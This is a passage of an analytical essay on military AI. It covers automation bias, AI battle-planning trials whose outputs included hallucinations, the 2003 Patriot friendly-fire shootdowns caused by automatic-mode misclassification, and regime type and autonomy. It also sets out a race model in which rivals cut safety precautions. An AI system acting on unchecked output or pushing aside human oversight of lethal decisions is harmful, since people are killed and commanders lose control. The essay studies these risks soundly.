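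The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is more solid and gives some support to the idea that training helps. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers do not claim to have proved that training caused the difference. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They also took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no one in danger.

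### Simulated dogfights and battle planning

The best-known contest between military software and a person took place in August 2020, at the end of the AlphaDogfight trials held by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight teams had written programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five rounds.

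The contest favoured the software in some ways. It was one against one with guns only, and the program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. The program could also make head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in pilots' training. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force flew a modified F-16 controlled by AI software, with safety pilots aboard, against a crewed F-16, but they did not announce who won.

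AlphaDogfight is good evidence that software can beat a person at a fast, narrow task. It does not show that full automation beats a human-machine team, because no team took part. A pilot who had to approve every turn would only have slowed the program down, but DARPA wanted software to fly the manoeuvres while the pilot managed the wider battle. A one-on-one gunfight gives that pilot almost nothing to do.

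The US Air Force has since tried using AI to plan battles in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first experiment, in 2025, Colonel Christopher Cannon claimed that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to a release that MilitarySpot reprinted as *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025).

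Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that in the second experiment, held in Las Vegas that July, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people without it. The U.S. Air Force reported that programs from two vendors in the same experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. In one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

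The second experiment thus improved speed and volume, with quality roughly unchanged. The volume can itself become a burden, because 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each, and if 70% are valid, someone or something has to weed out 90 bad ones per problem. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* highlighted hallucinations, which are among the harder errors for a hurried officer to spot because they are plausible but have no basis in fact.

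In the third experiment, in September 2025, software drafted courses of action, which are outline plans that a commander can choose between. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that drafting time fell from minutes or tens of minutes to tens of seconds. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the best of several AI tools also made fewer errors than military planners. The scenario involved several services and was of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover, so the planners may have done worse than usual. Picking the best tool after seeing the results also exaggerates the software's advantage.

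The Air Force, which wants the programme to succeed, ran these experiments and published the results itself. Its claims about speed are easy to believe because speed is simple to measure. Its claims about quality depend on who decides whether a plan is valid and by what standard. Despite the name of the series, the headline comparisons are between software and people, so they do not show whether an officer working with the best tool would do better than the tool alone.

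Operational use suggests that human-machine teams can save labour. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand. An armed force would value that saving even if its targeting were no better than before.

Machines have beaten people at some narrow tasks, but those people were working without machines of their own. The premise that full automation will not beat good human-machine teams therefore remains largely untested.

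### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, helped assess what had gone wrong. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two hit the friendly aircraft.

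Patriot's operators are in the loop in its semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in its automatic mode, in which the system fires unless they stop it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Anything arriving there in wartime was very likely to be hostile. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy aircraft and missiles.

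On the night of 22 March the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply. They fired in what they took to be self-defence.

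The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains why every check failed:

- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show.
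- Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Hawley's 2007 report puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight. The inquiry's figure deserves the most weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides.

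US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

A person was involved in this decision, but automatic mode would probably have produced the same outcome. The crew were supposed to check the radar and software, but their picture of the threat came from those same systems. Their only other test was the electronic query, which could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A controller with a view of the whole sky might have recognised the Tornado, and the inquiry thought a fuller picture would have made this more likely.

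**The F/A-18.** After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to restore a human check. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In early April, radar interference created a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 when it switched on.

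Because of the safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that in another near-disaster during the war, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, so mistakes were made in both directions.

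SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board found the Patriots had too much autonomy, and that poor identification systems and a failure to combine data from different sensors had contributed to the friendly fire. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board calling the problem "not exactly a surprise." Hawley found that earlier tests had exposed classification errors, which the Army neither fully fixed nor told operators about. Crews therefore did not know when the machine was likely to err, so they lacked what they needed to review its decisions well. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

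### Whether training and better interfaces can repair the team

A defender of teaming can reply that these were bad teams. Someone could have loaded the missing code, narrowed the classification rules and waited for the radios. Crews who had practised spotting the system's mistakes might have held their fire. The West Point results fit this reply, as do Hawley's examples of other dangerous systems that people run safely: air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks.

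In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software intended to fix many of the faults that had shown up in Iraq. It also set up a coordination centre to give commanders a fuller view of the sky. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare, and the unit finished its scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

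The test shows that an army may struggle to provide good training even after fatal accidents and with senior officers paying attention. It doesn't show that good training fails, because the crews never received the training they were meant to have. Hawley wrote that by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight to firing decisions and taught operators to question what they saw on the screen. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. The same kinds of error recurred when tests departed from the script.

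Even generous training would not remove all of the difficulty. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army Research Laboratory's assessment, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events, and the more reliable a machine becomes, the less practice they get at catching its errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people accept more bad advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. Simulators can supply some of the missing practice, but Hawley points out that extreme situations, when people are most needed, are the hardest to train for.

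Better displays may help less than designers hope. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or how confident it was, made no significant difference to team performance. The F/A-18 case suggests a more basic improvement, which is to make sure that an officer always knows what the machine will do after the next order. Hawley complained that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

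More human control can also make a defence less effective. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission. Hawley judged that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. He still favours a high degree of automation against large missile salvos, which would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot.

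The Patriot crews also complicate the claim that democracies make better teams because they trust junior personnel. The battery that shot down the Tornado belonged to a democracy's army and was operating on its own with the authority to defend itself, so it had some of the freedom that advocates of the claim value. But the army had put inexperienced people in key posts, drilled them in set routines and taught them what Hawley calls "trusting the system without question".

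## Whether authoritarian states automate differently

The other two premises are that democratic forces make better human-machine teams because they trust junior personnel, and that authoritarian states will prefer full automation. Both rest on the assumption that a state's political system shapes how its army uses machines.

### How fear of a coup weakens an army

Authoritarian armies sometimes fight very well and sometimes very badly. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) traces the difference to how an army promotes officers, trains, arranges command and manages information. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict large exercises, keep decisions at the top and stop commanders from talking freely to one another. These measures make a coup harder to organise but make the army worse at fighting other states. Talmadge expects a regime with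 ambitious aims abroad and no serious coup threat to adopt the more effective practices usually associated with democracies.

She tests this by comparing North and South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran and Iraq during their war in the 1980s. None of the four was a democracy, so regime type in the broad sense cannot explain why some fought better than others. Practices also changed over time and differed between units of the same army.

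Talmadge wrote about conventional war, not AI, but the practices she describes affect whether people can correct a machine. Centralised command takes away operators' authority to overrule the software, secrecy between units cuts them off from independent information, and a lack of realistic exercises leaves them with little practice at spotting errors.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western militaries may be particularly well placed to use AI because they have long delegated decisions. The Patriot crews in Iraq had the authority to decide, but without good training and outside information, they still shot down friendly aircraft.

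China is a mixed case in Talmadge's terms. Its People's Liberation Army (PLA) has ambitious aims abroad, and *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues that it is built for war rather than for suppressing the population, with exceptions such as the Hong Kong garrison. Yet Xi Jinping distrusts his commanders. According to Deng (2026), in *Xi Can Never Trust His Own Military*, Xi has absolute control of the armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission, but he has to rely on vice chairmen who know the profession and can build their own power bases. In January 2026 he removed one of them, Zhang Youxia, along with Liu Zhenli, the head of the commission's Joint Staff Department. Official newspapers accused them of corruption and of undermining the chairman's authority.

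Such distrust could distort the information that AI needs. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) contends that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. If so, a decision-support system that draws on their reports will repeat the distortion, and a commander may find it harder to detect in the system's output than in a memo from an officer he knows to be a flatterer. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot say how much damage it does. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* warns that outsiders lack the reliable access needed even to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

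The premise about better teams therefore needs rewording. An army can build good teams more easily if its rulers do not fear it. Democracies are more likely to have such armies, but some authoritarian states have them too, and a democracy still has to do the training.

### Whose decisions the machine takes over

Horowitz considered regime type in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), cautioning that a focus on rich democracies such as the United States might miss important trends elsewhere. In a later article in the *Texas National Security Review*, he argues that autocratic governments "which do not trust their people in the first place" will find it attractive to hand some military decisions to algorithms and so depend less on people to fight. Roff, on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva, applies similar reasoning to repression at home, and adds that autonomous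 weapons never ask for more money. She concedes that people might eventually rise up against a ruler who used machines this way, but thinks a ruler with enough resources, foreign aid and technology might survive.

Neither argument shows that a distrustful ruler would let machines choose when and what to attack. Replacing a lieutenant with a machine removes someone who might disobey, but letting the machine choose its attacks also takes that decision away from the ruler, who may be as reluctant to give it to software as to a general. He would have to trust the engineers who wrote the software and the officers who could change its instructions. An officer who seized control of a large robotic force would also need fewer accomplices for a coup than one who had to persuade thousands of soldiers.

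An authoritarian ruler might ideally want weapons that obey a few trusted people at headquarters, without involving the junior officers he distrusts. This works only while headquarters can communicate with the weapons. If an enemy jams the link, the ruler must let the machine decide, let someone nearby decide, or forgo the attack. His distrust of people does not determine which he will choose.

Democracies have their own reasons to automate. Sauer and Schörnig argue in *Killer Drones* that the interests and norms thought to make democracies peaceful also make uncrewed, and eventually autonomous, weapons especially appealing to democratic leaders. Horowitz adds that AI can reduce the risk to soldiers and the burden of war on the population. Rich countries with small populations or high labour costs, such as Australia and Canada, often struggle to recruit soldiers, so they have an incentive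 to buy machines instead.

Almost every kind of government has a motive to build autonomous weapons, so when an authoritarian state builds them, that is only weak evidence that authoritarian states favour them. Work's forecast would gain support only if authoritarian states automated more than democracies with similar enemies and manufacturing capacity.

### What Chinese writers and officials want from AI

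China's military plans describe three overlapping phases of modernisation. "Mechanization" supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft. "Informatization" links them through data networks. "Intelligentization" uses AI to automate operations and support decisions. Chinese writers call the resulting form of war "intelligentized warfare" and expect each side to attack the command centres, supply hubs and communications that hold the other's forces together. AI would help commanders find these weak points and attack them sooner.

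People keep an important place in this doctrine. In 2021 remarks reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Human-machine teaming and the future of Great Power Competition*, Robert Work quoted the director of the Chinese military's science and technology commission as saying that combining artificial and human intelligence would produce the best results. Work said that the Chinese call this "human machine hybrid intelligence", consider it the highest form of intelligence, and believe that the side that masters it will have the advantage in making decisions.

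This is hard to reconcile with his 2015 forecast that authoritarian regimes would gravitate towards total automation. Work did not withdraw the forecast in these remarks, but he now presented China as a rival in human-machine teaming. He also took Kasparov's conclusion from chess to imply that less experienced people with machines and better processes could beat Americans, who liked to say that they had the stronger people because they had more operational experience. Work's thinking had already shifted in 2018, when he told Defense & Aerospace Report that China hoped to leap ahead of the United States through AI, autonomous vehicles and swarms, and that the American lead was shrinking.

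Chinese military publications consistently say that final decisions and responsibility must remain with human commanders, according to the Royal Australian Air Force. On paper this is stricter than the American directive, which allows a weapon to select targets after launch, but the difference may be smaller in practice. An officer in a one-party state has good political reasons to write that the party's commanders must stay in charge, regardless of what engineers are building. And a commander who orders a swarm attack can claim to have made the final decision even if the drones then choose their own targets.

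High-level plans are also poor indicators of what a military develops in practice, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and sceptics can dismiss public statements as empty talk. CSET researchers have therefore read what officers and engineers write for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022 about the obstacles they faced. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, a CSET account of Bresnick's findings, reports that many of these experts feared rapid, uncontrollable escalation, possibly even to nuclear war. Chinese scholars also worry about whether the systems are safe and reliable, although some still regard military AI as necessary for any modern army.

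These writers do not seem to expect machines to solve the problem of untrustworthy officers. But critics who publish in journals may have little influence over what the PLA buys.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement documents come closer to practice than doctrine does. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The same researchers drew on this work in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They found the PLA asking for, among other things:

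- swarms of aerial drones that can identify, track and coordinate attacks on an enemy
- software to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and track ships
- decision-support systems that combine large amounts of data and help commanders anticipate an enemy's movements
- tools to follow foreign news, predict social unrest and make deepfakes.

Many of the requests set short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is trying out existing technology instead of waiting for a breakthrough. But the requests show only what the PLA wants, and some of these projects will fail or never reach field units.

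Several Chinese programmes closely resemble American ones. The PLA wants large numbers of small, cheap drones, as the Pentagon did in its Replicator initiative. It has also asked for networks similar to the Pentagon's project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. If authoritarian rule produced a distinctive preference for automation, the two countries' programmes would probably differ more.

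Authoritarian states do differ in how they automate command. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that Chinese leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it would be overmatched in a fast-moving war. The PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems in place of its weak and inexperienced officers. War on the Rocks makes the related argument that Xi's purges and his military's enthusiasm for AI are both responses to the problem of keeping control of an army whose competence he doubts. Its argument draws on more than 145,000 articles published in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, between 2018 and June 2026.

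This is the best support for Work's suspicion about distrustful rulers, but it concerns software that advises commanders rather than weapons that fire by themselves. A general who relies too heavily on software because he distrusts his staff is still in the loop. He risks automation bias, and fewer people around him are willing to say that the software's assessment is wrong. An enemy could make this worse by flooding social media with false signals, since some of the requested tools rely on public data.

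Centralisation may also keep the PLA from benefiting fully from its AI tools. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suspects that centralisation will inhibit the use of decision-support systems, and doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled people. If a system produces a recommendation in ten seconds but a unit must wait an hour for permission to act on it, much of the speed is wasted. A ruler could reduce the delay by delegating to the unit or by letting the machine act, but so far the evidence does not show China settling on either.

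Claims about fully autonomous Chinese weapons rest on weaker evidence. *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted by The Indian Express, cites two unnamed US officials who said that China was developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. The procurement documents are consistent with part of this claim, since they include swarms that coordinate attacks. But a swarm could find its targets and divide them among its drones, and still wait for an operator's approval. At a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison but showed the destruction of a missile launcher only in an animated film.

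### Russia and Ukraine

In 2014 Russian planners set a goal of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. This is the official plan closest to Work's forecast, but it would still have left most Russian combat power under human control. "Combat power" can also be measured in different ways.

Progress was slower than the goal implied. In 2018 Russia tested an uncrewed armed vehicle in Syria, which lost its signal and missed targets. The vehicle failed without a signal because it depended on remote operators. Horowitz also described the Uran-9, one of the robotic tanks Russia was deploying at the time, as remotely piloted. The failure in Syria therefore shows that Russia was struggling with remote control, but it is little evidence of how well Russian weapons could choose targets alone. It also gave Russian engineers a practical reason to want more autonomy, and engineers in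 a democracy would have had the same reason.

The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, also began as a human-piloted weapon, and Russia added autonomous targeting features during the war in Ukraine. The two US officials went further, telling the *Times* that Russia was building Lancets that could circle and pick targets autonomously. They spoke anonymously, gave no public evidence, and may have had an interest in describing rivals as less restrained. Their claim could also describe either a Lancet that picks out a vehicle and waits for its operator to confirm, or one that attacks whatever matches a type of target in its memory.

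Ukraine has moved in the same direction. Its forces, outnumbered and outspent, turned hobbyists' racing drones into weapons, some of which later gained autonomous capabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian commander as saying that his side "already conduct fully robotic operations without human intervention". The quotation is second-hand and could describe anything from robots clearing mines to weapons choosing their own targets, so it deserves the same caution as the American officials' claims about Russia. Still, it would be odd to treat such statements as a sign of authoritarian habits in Russia but of ingenuity in Ukraine.

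Russia and Ukraine make a useful comparison because they are fighting the same war, in which both face jamming and lose large numbers of soldiers and drones. Russia is an autocracy and Ukraine is a democracy that relies heavily on improvisation by junior personnel and volunteers, yet both have given their drones more autonomy. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine has fewer people and more foreign help, but regime type seems to add little to an explanation of this change.

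### Israel, South Korea and the United States

Israel is a rich country with a small population and has long faced rocket attacks. Horowitz calls it a classic example of a country with more capital than labour. By 2017 it was funding software to predict rocket launches and analyse video. Lieutenant Colonel Nurit Cohen Inger, who led the unit that assessed AI for the Israeli military, said that AI "can influence every step and small decision in a conflict", a view that would be no surprise from a Chinese general.

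South Korea, also a democracy, developed an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, to protect the demilitarised zone from a North Korean attack. Horowitz classes it as semi-autonomous. A long, fixed border that few people should ever cross is an obvious place for such a machine under any form of government.

The United States is spending heavily too. The Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every branch of the military to adopt AI and "accelerate like hell". Some researchers think China spends a comparable amount, but neither country publishes enough to check. Autonomous weapons have also spread beyond a few great powers. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that around 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s.

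One American case fits the idea that trusted officers slow automation. The US military declined to fund further development of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance. Pilots hold high status in American air forces and had little reason to welcome a machine that might do their job. A ruler who had just purged his air force commanders might push such a programme through more easily.

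But this explanation depends on how established organisations protect themselves, which they do outside democracies too. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier but used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships, because admirals had built their careers on battleships. The United States and Japan had very different governments in the 1920s and 1930s, but both had less invested in battleships, and both saw that a carrier could strike on its own.

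### Regime type, battlefield need or industrial capacity

Quantitative studies of the spread of armed drones give some idea of how much regime type matters. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. Countries that faced territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones of any kind, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones.

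A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), covered 1994 to 2019 and found no significant effect of regime type up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. The study attributes the change to China's entry into the export market, which made it easier for non-democracies in particular to buy them. Much of the difference therefore lay in who was willing to sell to autocrats, though someone looking only at the later years might have concluded that autocrats particularly wanted drones.

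These studies count drones, most of which people fly remotely, so they cannot directly test a preference for autonomy. Counting autonomous weapons would be much harder. As Horowitz points out, a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version would look the same from outside, because the difference is in the software. A state could also change the software without telling anyone.

The available evidence suggests that battlefield need best explains which tasks states automate and when. Russia and Ukraine gave drones more autonomy under the same wartime pressures, South Korea built a sentry for a border it had to watch constantly, and Israel worked on predicting rockets because it was under rocket fire. Industrial capacity better explains how much a state can attempt. China and the United States can afford swarms, uncrewed jets and command networks at once. Capacity matters more for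 advanced AI than for simple weapons. Ukraine built its arsenal from cheap commercial parts, but training a complex AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and Bresnick notes that China still depends on foreign chips for this.

Regime type explains less, though it probably matters inside headquarters. A ruler's distrust of subordinates can determine who sees the software's output, who may challenge it and whether people supply it with honest data. Work's premise that authoritarian states will prefer full automation has little support. A narrower, more credible claim is that such states are more tempted to use decision-support systems in place of officers they neither trust nor train well. Work's premise would be stronger with evidence that China or Russia routinely carried out attacks without human involvement when the United States, in similar conditions, kept people involved.

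This makes the wider claim about democracies harder to defend. China also wants to combine people and machines, so American teams have to be better than Chinese ones, and a crew does not learn when to distrust its radar just by living in a free country.

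## How rivalry pushes states to accept more risk

Russia and Ukraine gave their drones more autonomy because both faced jamming and heavy losses. States that are not at war also respond to each other's weapons. A government that believes a rival is about to overtake it may field a system before its engineers know how it will behave, and the rival may then do the same. How much risk states accept depends on what each thinks it would lose by falling behind, and on whether an unsafe weapon is useful to the army that owns it.

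### The security dilemma and the arms race

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make other states feel less safe, so they arm in turn. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre applies it to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, Scharre cautions that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, because a rival that feels weaker may be slower to attack. But if the rival responds and both sides spend heavily without changing the balance between them, they have wasted the money and may also have made war worse. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining much.

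"Arms race" is a narrower term than "security dilemma". Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which covers states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, with rates of 20 or 25% possible. Two states can therefore be in a security dilemma without being in an arms race, for instance if each keeps changing what it buys in response to the other while its total budget grows at the normal rate.

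### The Beijing parade and the American response

In September 2025 Xi Jinping hosted Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un at a military parade in Beijing, where Chinese forces displayed several models of drone designed to fly into battle autonomously alongside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told the *New York Times*, in a report reprinted by The Indian Express, that the Pentagon had concluded its own combat drone programme was behind China's. Officials pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence company, began making similar-looking drones at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap.

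The sequence looks like a security dilemma, although the parade probably explains the hurry better than the existence of the programme, since a factory that starts production six months after a parade must have been planned before it. Observers at a parade can also see only that a drone exists, not whether it can find a target. According to the same report, it is unclear which country is furthest ahead, because many programmes are still in development and governments keep their budgets secret. Intelligence officers therefore have to infer a rival's progress from its factories, displays and arms sales. Officials have reason to assume the worst, because overestimating China wastes money, while underestimating it might help to lose a war.

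Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told the *Times* that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent. He sells such weapons, so he has an interest in saying this, but he may well be right about the motive. Even if he is, the dilemma remains, because the other side cannot tell a drone built to deter an attack from one built to carry out an attack.

### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

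The Pentagon's latest request as of spring 2026, more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, is only a rough measure of American effort because money for AI is spread across many programmes. Funding is also slow to produce weapons. In August 2023 Pentagon leaders launched the Replicator initiative to field several thousand uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. When the deadline arrived, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who gave the same estimate. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, as The Washington Times (2025) noted. Officials told MeriTalk of major progress, with hundreds of drones delivered and thousands more on contract. The officials in both accounts agree on how many drones had arrived and differ only in how far they count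 orders as progress.

The *Wall Street Journal* investigated the shortfall and found that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers required, according to Responsible Statecraft. Some were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could direct large numbers of different drones in an attack. It has since moved the programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within US Special Operations Command. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced the first purchase under Replicator 2, a second phase for defences against drones.

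The Pentagon accepted more technical risk than usual by choosing unfinished systems and setting a two-year deadline. The visible result was a shortage of drones. This is some evidence that a military that rushes may end up with too few weapons rather than many dangerous ones.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a much larger reorganisation, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services (Reuters, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). A four-star officer would lead it, and each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019.

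The command is still being planned. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November and reports its timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

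Fear of China is only part of the case for the command. Hegseth also argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread low-cost precision weapons, and that the United States needs quantity as well as quality. The memo tasks the command with "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop American weapons than the United States spends to build them. An American defence secretary might have drawn that lesson from the war in Ukraine even if China had no drones.

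Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people intend. The remark shows that a senior decision-maker sees a trade-off between speed and safety and has chosen speed, but it does not show how many tests anyone has skipped as a result.

### A model of racing to be first

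Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give the best-known mathematical account of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it also applies to other races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). For a weapon, a lower *s* might mean a skipped test or a shortened review. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

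A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so the most capable team nearly always wins if *μ* is 10, while the team that takes the fewest precautions usually wins if *μ* is 0.1.

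Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then face the same problem, choose the same *s* and win with probability 1/*n*. The equilibrium follows from asking what a team would gain and lose by lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

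1. The team's chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. The cut changes the result only if the team's capability is less than *ε* below that of its best rival. Since its capability could be anywhere in a range of width *μ*, the chance of this is *ε*/*μ*.
2. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. A win is worth *s* on average, because the project succeeds with probability *s*. A rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), and the difference is *se*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
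3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.
4. The gain equals the loss when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*). Above this level of safety it pays to cut further, and below it to add precautions. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, teams choose complete safety whenever *μ* is at least *ne*.

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project more dangerous. If *e* is halved, two teams choose complete safety.

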